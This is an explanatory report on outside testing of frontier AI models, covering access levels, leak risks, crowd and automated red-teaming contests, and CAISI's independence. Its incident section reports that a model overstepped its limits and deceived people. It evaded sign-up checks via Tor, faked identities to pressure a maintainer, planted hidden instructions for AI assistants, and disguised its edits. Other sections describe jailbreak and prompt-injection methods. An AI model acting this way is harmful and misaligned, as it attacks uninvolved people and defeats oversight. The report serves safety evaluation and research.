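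Even at AL3, a tester has to trust that the company gave her the right model and complete records. Brundage and colleagues have a separate four-level scale for audits of whole companies, and an auditor could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Does deeper access find more?

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues summarise its evidence as showing that black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is an odd six-word phrase, a tester could send millions of ordinary prompts without finding it, but examining the model's internals might reveal something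 unusual.

In 2025, Che and colleagues tested the idea on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, after developers had applied various methods for removing dangerous knowledge. They attacked the models with specially written inputs, as a black-box tester would, and by tampering with the weights or activations. Tampering could recover knowledge that the removal methods had only suppressed, and brief fine-tuning was often enough.

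These attacks may exaggerate the danger from a product like ChatGPT, because a criminal can't tamper with a closed model. Che and colleagues partly addressed this concern by finding that a model's resistance to tampering helped predict its resistance to new attacks through its inputs. Tampering therefore gave a cautious estimate of what a determined user might eventually achieve by typing.

The evidence is limited because the models were much smaller than frontier models, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed one. Casper also worked on all three papers, so they are not independent.

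The best-documented government findings mostly needed less access than AL3. AISI and CAISI broke OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards using unguarded versions of the models, skilled attackers and good documentation. As far as the companies' accounts show, the testers did not have access to gradients. For finding jailbreaks, the most useful increase in access is therefore probably from a public account to something like AL1. The case for AL3 is stronger for detecting backdoors and deliberate underperformance, because testers can't rely on the model's outputs in those cases.

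### What testers have received

Companies do not report access in a standard form, and how much time testers had is often the hardest detail to find. The table compares the 2026 tests whose conditions AISI has described with three tests from 2025.

| Model | Outside testers | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | AISI and CAISI | Helpful-only model, several versions of the classifiers and their scores, internal documents | Repeated rounds before and after release |
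| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | AISI | Details of the safeguards, monitors' reasoning, individual protections switched off | May to August |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Access before release | Less than a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | AISI | Two successive checkpoints | First findings published six days after the announcement |
| Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and five others (July 2026) | AISI | Developers' cyber classifiers off | 122 runs; AISI stopped them on 28 July |
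| Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | AISI | Full reasoning, cyber classifiers off | Results published within three months of the July tests |

The figure for Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's system card, a company's published report on a model's abilities and tests. Apollo Research is a private organisation that tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. Less than a week is under a quarter of the time that counts as adequate under the Code. The two longer campaigns in 2025 were joint work on safeguards, and the developer kept making repairs during them, so they are not evidence that testers usually get months to examine a new release.

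In October 2026, AISI had deeper access than an ordinary customer, but it was still close to AL1. Its testers could read everything the models wrote while reasoning, but they lacked the information about training that they needed to explain confidently why the models behaved as they did.

### What could go wrong

Developers' reluctance to give outside testers access is at least partly justified by security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the test ends. The list draws on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google, which has an interest in how much access companies must give.

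The worst outcome would be losing the model's weights. Testers who work through an API never hold the weights, but deeper access can reveal some information about them. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which Carlini and colleagues used token probabilities to work out details of a model's design.

Suppose the last step of a model turns 8,000 internal numbers into scores for 100,000 possible tokens. Each list of scores is then a mixture of the same 8,000 patterns, whatever the prompt. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 8,000 lists can calculate the number of patterns, which is the model's width. The attack reveals a trade secret and part of the final layer, but very little of the whole model.

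Testers can also leak secrets. A competitor who saw a breakdown of the training data would learn how the company built its model, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The test results are sensitive too, because a file of working jailbreaks, with notes on which filters each one evades, would be very useful to a criminal.

A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. Keeping the weights at the developer's offices would not prevent this, because the harmful material is in the model's answers.

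Finally, giving testers access takes staff time. Company staff have to set up accounts, remove secrets from documents and answer questions, often in the weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate from scratch. A large company can manage this for a few testers, but it would be much harder for hundreds.

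### AISI's July 2026 incident

The RUSI report's categories mostly concern what people might do with a model or its secrets. But in July 2026, during a test at AISI, a model attacked strangers on its own initiative.

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It reports 122 runs across seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As was usual in its cyber tests at the time, AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models open internet access so they could download tools.

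AISI stressed that the public could not buy the models in this configuration. But Mythos 5 was already in use outside Anthropic. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that members of the invitation-only Project Glasswing had access to it without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5.

The task was a capture-the-flag challenge on a small simulated network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) relays Anthropic's account. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, which made the task very difficult, perhaps impossible, to solve within the rules. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for the project it thought the machine downloaded software from,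 and settled on one run by developers who had nothing to do with the test.

Mythos 5 then attempted a supply-chain attack through that project. The model used the anonymity network Tor and a proxy service to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, and submitted a malicious change to the project. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the change, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

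One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. Staff found the malicious change and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

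They later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it had not told the agents to avoid attacking people over the internet. But the faulty instructions can't fully explain what happened, because in some runs an agent misbehaved despite having what it needed to solve the task properly.

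### What the October investigations found

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that the company's usual cyber safeguards had been off and that AISI no longer enabled internet access by default. Constantin reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

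*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026), examined whether Mythos 5 had sincerely mistaken the maintainer, a real person, for part of the exercise. The team replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. During long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's work into a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let the model continue.

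After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added as well, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers concluded that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The inference was invalid because human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been careless, some of its mistakes would probably have supported the opposite conclusion.

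Eight models also went through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four each had a rate of 1% or lower. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often but suspected an alignment test more often, which may partly explain the improvement. Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

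The researchers who investigated the incident considered the models' full reasoning crucial to understanding it. They suspected that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but could not confirm this without details of the training process. AL3 would provide some of the missing information.

### Was this a failure of government testing?

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. iTnews also reports that AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

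Private testers had comparable accidents. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. It found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search was incomplete, and staff found the fourth only while collecting transcripts for METR to review. That incident dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for months. Irregular, which tests models for leading developers, describes a similar problem in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It had accidentally left internet access available in a few tests, and some models used it to take offensive action in the real world.

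Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together different failures. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, for example, while Anthropic's earlier tests were connected by accident. He said the common problem was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that dedicated monitoring should have been running from the start.

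Cutting off the internet altogether would make the tests safer but less realistic. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, because testers have to get close to the threat they are measuring. His company sells such tests, but his point is sound, because testers can't see whether a model would attack people on GitHub if it can't reach the site. A convincing simulation might show this, though GPT-6 Astra's frequent suspicion shows how hard it is to make one.

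### One secured body or hundreds of account holders

The more people have deep access, the more likely it is that at least one of them will lose a password or misuse a model. If each account holder independently had a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance of this happening to at least one of 300 holders would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The real chances are unknown, and a government body also has many employees who could make a mistake, but the calculation shows why companies resist giving helpful-only models to many researchers.

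The risk also depends on what a thief would gain. Someone who steals an ordinary researcher's API login gets roughly what any paying customer has, so hundreds of such accounts add little danger. Government testing makes a breach less likely, but a breach at AISI could be far worse because it holds details of several companies' safeguards and ways to defeat them. The RUSI report doesn't settle which risk is greater, since it covers only private and independent evaluators.

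In a separate case, AISI reported in July 2026 that a model had tried to cheat in a way that could have succeeded if the institute's own infrastructure had been less secure. A small university group running the same test might not have had equally strong defences. It might also have had nobody watching for Tor traffic, and could have learned about an attack like Mythos 5's only when GitHub complained. These risks are a good reason to restrict tests that combine an unguarded model with internet access to organisations that can contain them, but a much weaker reason to restrict a study of how often a public chatbot gives bad medical advice.

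### Interfaces, enclaves and vetting

A company can offer testers deeper tools through an API, which researchers call structured access. The tester sends a request, the company's computers calculate the activations or fine-tune the model, and the tester receives only the result. The company can log each request and limit how many a tester makes, which would make an attack like Carlini and colleagues' slower and easier to notice.

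A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed program and hides the data inside, even from the computer's owner. The developer puts in the model and the tester puts in her private questions. The results come out, but the tester never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so the developer can't train the next model to pass them. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models. Enclaves also still required all parties to be online at the same time.

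Companies can use simpler methods to share sensitive documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the testing team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too secret even for that, an AI system could analyse or summarise it for them. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic similarly let a small number of researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed.

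Companies also need to vet testers, because neither an interface nor an enclave stops a tester from misusing what a helpful-only model tells her. Hurel and colleagues recommend established security principles, such as giving each tester only the access her work requires and ending it on a set date. A biologist checking whether a model can explain how to grow a virus needs the model's unguarded answers on that subject, but not its gradients or its help with hacking. Vetting is practical for a few dozen specialists, but for hundreds of researchers, someone would have to pay for the checks and decide who passes. If the developer did both, it could turn away its critics on security grounds.

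## Does a crowd of testers find what a small expert team misses?

Restricting deep access to a few organisations lowers the risk of a leak, but it also means fewer people look for flaws. The public contests that companies and governments have backed since 2023 give some idea of how much that matters. Most participants contributed little, but a handful found flaws that a team chosen in advance might well have missed.

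### Attempts and methods

Testers are more likely to find a rare flaw if they make more attempts. If p is the chance that one attempt exposes the flaw and n is the number of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a flaw that appears once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of finding it is about 26% with 3,000 attempts and about 95% with 30,000.

Three hundred researchers sending 100 queries each could make 30,000 attempts, but one person with a script could make as many. A crowd therefore needs some advantage besides volume.

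A crowd of testers can outperform a small expert team if its members use different methods. Suppose the team has a 60% chance of finding a flaw and a lone researcher has a 20% chance. If ten researchers use independent methods, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one of them finds it about 89% of the time. If all ten share one method, which works either for everyone or for no one, they find it only 20% of the time. The crowd needs at least five independent methods to beat the team, since four give it a 59% chance and five give it 67%.

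The 89% figure holds only if each researcher is still as likely to find a flaw after the others have missed it. In practice, some flaws are harder for everybody to find. Suppose each researcher has a 40% chance of finding each flaw in one half, and the other half require knowledge of virology that none of them has. The average chance is still 20%, but ten researchers would find over 99% of the first half and none of the second. That is about 50% overall, which is less than the expert team finds.

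The first formula is also a simplification, because it treats attempts as independent, whereas people learn from failed attempts and try something better. It also counts a flaw as found once it appears, although a tester who doesn't know chemistry may not recognise a dangerous answer.

### The contests

The DEF CON exercise of August 2023 was broad but shallow. About 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, in sessions of only 50 minutes. Later contests ran for days or weeks and paid for results.

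Anthropic twice had outsiders test its Constitutional Classifiers. In the first round, it invited people to a bounty programme, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that drew detailed answers to all ten. It then opened a demo to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels to pass. HackerOne helped run this second round and describes it in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

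Gray Swan, a company that tests models for developers, held a contest on its online platform, the Arena, in March and April 2025. AISI sponsored the contest, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, for instance by getting an agent acting as a medical clerk to hand over another patient's records. Several of the 22 models were not yet public, and participants saw all of them under invented names. A crowd can therefore help test models before release, at least when the task is to get past a model's safeguards.

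Late in 2025, Gray Swan ran a narrower contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint of it.

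| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invited round | 183 | Over 3,000 hours of work | No universal jailbreak | Nobody |
| Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 | One universal jailbreak | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with the universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan and AISI, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (about 3.4%) | 161 people won prizes; the top five tied |
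| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 (about 3.2%) | The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% |

Participants in both Gray Swan contests broke every model, but success rates varied widely between models. In the spring 2025 contest, they ranged from about 1.5% of attempts against the most resistant model to 6.5% against the least. In the later contest, they ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now old, and participants could see more of each agent's task than a real attacker usually would.

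Gray Swan has repeated the second contest several times in 2026. In October it launched its largest contest yet by prize money, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a sponsor's report on a model in the contest, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. Gray Swan had apparently not published the results by early December.

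### A few people find most of the flaws

The five leaders of the spring 2025 contest each had exactly 924 "unique breaks", according to Gray Swan (2025). The person in tenth place had 835. The company does not explain the leaders' score, but 924 is 44 times 21, so each of them had probably broken every target on 21 of the 22 models. If so, any one of the five could have found nearly everything that the other participants found between them, and a small team of those five would have done as well as the crowd.

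But nobody knew beforehand who the five would be. On the original Arena, which opened in September 2024, the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at getting models to ignore their rules. An organisation that recruited from computer science departments would probably have overlooked this person. OpenAI might have too, since it favoured people with higher degrees or industry experience when choosing testers for GPT-4. A contest can therefore help identify talented testers even when most entrants find nothing new.

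In the late 2025 contest, a tenth of the participants did most of the work. Dziemian and colleagues looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three different scenarios. They found five, and four of these each came entirely from one person. The most widely applicable family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If its inventor had not taken part, the contest might not have found it, although someone else could have had the same idea later.

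Anthropic's public demo is the best evidence that a crowd can find what a small expert team misses. Only one of 339 people found a universal jailbreak, and it took five days before anyone got through all the levels. Ten people picked at random from the 339 would have had a 3% chance of including that person. Expert teams aren't picked at random, so a good team's chance of success would be higher.

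The public demo is hard to compare with the invited round because those 183 people attacked a prototype, while the public attacked a later version. The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic's system wrongly flagged only an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. If Anthropic had loosened the filter to achieve this, the public may have had an easier target. AISI's small teams have also found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested, though with far more help from the developers. In the demo, a larger group succeeded where a smaller one had failed, but a well-supported expert team might have succeeded too.

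### Do more attempts keep finding new flaws?

In the late 2025 contest, successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The rise would have slowed if participants had been running out of flaws to find, so this looks like a strong argument for more testers.

The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. A participant who found an attack that worked could change a few words and score again, so the line partly reflects how often people reused successful attacks.

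Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario, and 0.5% succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the chance of all 324 attempts failing in a given scenario would have been 0.995^324, or about 20%. That would have left roughly 7 scenarios with no successful attempts, but there were 24. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but a few scenarios seem to have been fairly easy and many hard for everyone. More people making the same kind of attempt would have added successes mostly in the easy scenarios.

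Successful attacks also differ in value, which a simple count doesn't show. Dziemian and colleagues tried each attack in a sample of successful ones on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the 276 that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer trying to fix a strong model would learn much more from the 44 than from the 276.

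CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives another reason to repeat such contests. Models become resistant to a fixed set of known attacks, while real attackers keep inventing new ones and adapting them to each target. CAISI and AISI receive the full data from the late 2025 contest, which they can use to improve their own tests.

The organisers chose the targets in all of these contests, so none of them measures how well a crowd notices a danger that nobody has thought of. Outsiders have found such flaws on their own. Researchers discovered, for example, that GPT-3.5 would leak its training data in response to an odd request, a finding that would not have won a prize in a contest with 44 listed targets.

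### What different people notice

A varied group of testers helps most when its members know different things. IMDA (2026), Singapore's regulator for media and technology, compared attempts in English and Khmer, the language of Cambodia, to get protected information out of a model. It took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but a simple question in Khmer worked at once. IMDA thinks the model may have had too little Khmer training data to recognize that several phrases referred to the same secret.

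Even a highly skilled team of English speakers could have spent its hour on the English version and reported that the model was fairly well defended. The Khmer speaker needed no skill at attacking models. One comparison can't show how common such gaps are. A team could find some of them with translation software, but someone would first have to think of checking Khmer.

Some public exercises recruit for this kind of variety. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses three of them, including a Singaporean challenge on cultural bias in nine countries and languages, and a late 2024 NIST pilot open to all US residents. People who live with a stereotype are more likely to recognise it in a model's answer, and computer security training can't replace that experience.

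Outsiders can also help measure what a model can do. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, held a hacking contest in which several outside teams built AI agents to compete alongside its own. According to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Palisade's agent came second among the AI teams. If Palisade had relied on its own agent alone, it would have slightly underestimated what AI could do at the time.

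### Lessons from software bug bounties

Software companies have paid outsiders to find security flaws for much longer. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Bounty hunters supplied 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's, so they found many flaws that staff had missed, though most of the fixed flaws came from other sources. Each programme cost a little under $600,000 over the three years, which compared well with the cost of hiring full-time researchers.

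In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart and colleagues found that a bug bounty hunter's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls fast, and that higher rewards barely offset this. Hunters do better by moving to a newly launched programme, where easy bugs remain. An organisation that wants to find hard bugs therefore benefits from a steady supply of new people with different expertise, although each of them faces more competition.

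The research only partly supports the idea that a bigger crowd makes a product safer, because neither study isolates the effect of extra hunters on the number of severe flaws. It does suggest that a crowd testing a new AI model in its first weeks should find more flaws per person than one that arrives a year later, because a new model, like a newly launched bounty programme, still has its easy flaws.

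### False reports and missing experts

A crowd also creates work for whoever has to review its reports. In the late 2025 contest, participants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging after seeing the agent's responses, and only 13% passed. Gray Swan could handle the volume because software did most of the judging. In most scenarios, a program could check whether the agent had taken a specific action, such as opening the garage door. For the spring contest, AISI's staff also had to rule on appeals.

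Software can't easily check whether a set of laboratory instructions would really produce a virus. A lawyer who is good at tricking models might get one to produce such instructions and not know whether they were right. Someone with the relevant training then has to read them, and if hundreds of people submit plausible but wrong instructions in the last weeks before a launch, the few qualified readers become the bottleneck. Anthropic reduced this problem by writing the forbidden questions itself, so its participants needed to be skilled at jailbreaking but not at chemistry.

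Small specialist teams have an advantage in these subjects. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A crowd would have added little on the first two models, whose weaknesses a small team had already exposed. For the other two, a crowd might still turn up the one person in 339 who can get through.

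An organiser can also screen the crowd. Besides its public contests, Gray Swan runs private ones for developers, sometimes using models without safeguards. Participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. Gray Swan builds the simulated environments, has third parties try to escape from them, and monitors what the agents do. This avoids some of the danger of a small group running a risky test on its own equipment. But screening makes the crowd smaller and less varied, which reduces the crowd's main advantage over a small expert team.

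### When machines make the attempts

Testing agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, because the tester has to set up a realistic environment and plant the attack in it. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that this had shrunk the pool of people able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still had about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them interested.

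Automated red teaming, in which one AI model attacks another, could replace human testers. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI describes training an attacking model of the same name against a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

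OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers on an internal copy of the late 2025 arena. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and the human testers succeeded in 13%. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

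The gap between 84% and 13% probably overstates the automated attacker's advantage. GPT-5.1 was in Gray Swan's contest only for the last wave, so people had less time to study it than the other models. OpenAI does not state how many attempts each side made or what they cost, and it trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as it uses for some of its largest training runs of this kind. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain by uneven effort alone. For attacks with a clear target, a good automated attacker now seems to beat a crowd of people.

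It is less clear whether automated attackers find as wide a variety of attacks as people do. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists what looks like the same idea among the common strategies of human contestants in spring 2025, months before GPT-5.1 existed. GPT-Red may have rediscovered the idea and then used it far more effectively. OpenAI had acknowledged that earlier automated red teamers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work.

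A November 2026 study shows how repetition can mislead a developer. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared two automated attack tools on the same small model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). One tool broke into 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other broke into 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each tool's attacks, then tried unfamiliar attacks on both copies.

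The copy that had trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst test, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. A difference of eight tasks could be partly luck, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups the team tried. The researchers think the tools had earned rewards for rewording the same few tricks. This is the same problem as ten researchers sharing one method, but with thousands of attempts instead of ten people. The researchers then built a tool that earned extra reward for using a new technique. Models trained with it resisted standard attacks almost completely, though persistent attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks. The researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected copy of the small model.

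A low success rate is also less reassuring when attackers can make many attempts with little effort. The Decoder reported that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 98% chance of at least one success. A criminal with an automated attack tool could make that many very quickly, so defenders have to test at that scale too.

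A crowd of people no longer helps much with finding flaws by making many attempts. People are still needed to notice that a model answers differently in Khmer, or that it is doing something harmful for which nobody has written a test. An automated attacker trained like GPT-Red can't easily do this, because its training rewards it only for finding failures that someone has already defined.

Automation also favours whoever can pay for the computing power. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, to keep its capabilities away from criminals, and plans to continue human and third-party testing alongside it. AISI has built its own automated jailbreaking technique. A university researcher with $1,000 of API credit could not train a comparable system and would have to look for the kinds of flaws these systems miss.

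## How independent are the testers of governments and of AI companies?

Finding a flaw does little good if the tester can't report it. Independent testers can reach and report unwelcome conclusions without risking their jobs, funding or access to the next model. Government testers depend on politicians for much of this, while private testers depend on developers, who supply the models and sometimes the money.

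### The White House and CAISI

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed his order on frontier AI, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, the pause was to last while agencies implemented the order, but CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction.

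The reported reason was growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a good reason to keep some details secret, because a report explaining how testers got a working exploit out of a model would help criminals do the same. It is a weaker reason to stop publishing altogether, since AISI published how often Mythos Preview completed its simulated attacks without publishing the attacks themselves.

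Rivalry inside the administration may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda but didn't explain why one of them had to stop publishing.

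Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) of 26 June. He supported giving the NSA a large role in testing, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other evaluators, and that CAISI had used its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek to warn American businesses about security flaws in the company's models. CAISI and AISI's joint July assessment of Kimi K3 did become public, so the halt was apparently not total. But Kimi K3 is also a Chinese model, and Americans learned nothing new from the assessment about the safeguards on the products most of them use.

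CAISI also lost two directors. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

The White House meanwhile moved closer to running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage CAISI with him. It also reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official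 said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

On 8 November, the Associated Press report carried by ABC News described an informal arrangement under which CAISI officials would report to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who feared repercussions for current staff. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, but a serving White House official and two former officials with different concerns broadly agree on what was happening.

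Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. More money would help, since the centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget. But staff who owe a bigger budget to the president's advisers may find it harder to publish findings those advisers dislike.

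Political pressure could also make testers too harsh on a company. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". If officials wanted to punish a developer again, they could use a bad test result to justify it.

No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. But if someone did, outsiders would have no published report to compare with the developer's account.

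### Tests under secret rules

The administration has also kept the rules for its voluntary testing framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework, about six weeks after officials completed it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

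Sources leaked some of the contents to Axios, and its *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights are not public, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, and during those weeks the developer must limit its own employees' access to it. The framework excludes open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them once they are downloaded.

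June's executive order explains only part of the secrecy. It classifies the benchmarks for hacking ability, which keeps developers from training their models on the questions. But it doesn't require officials to either hide or publish the definition of a covered model or the list of participating companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had a national security reason or simply did not want advice from outside experts. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling."

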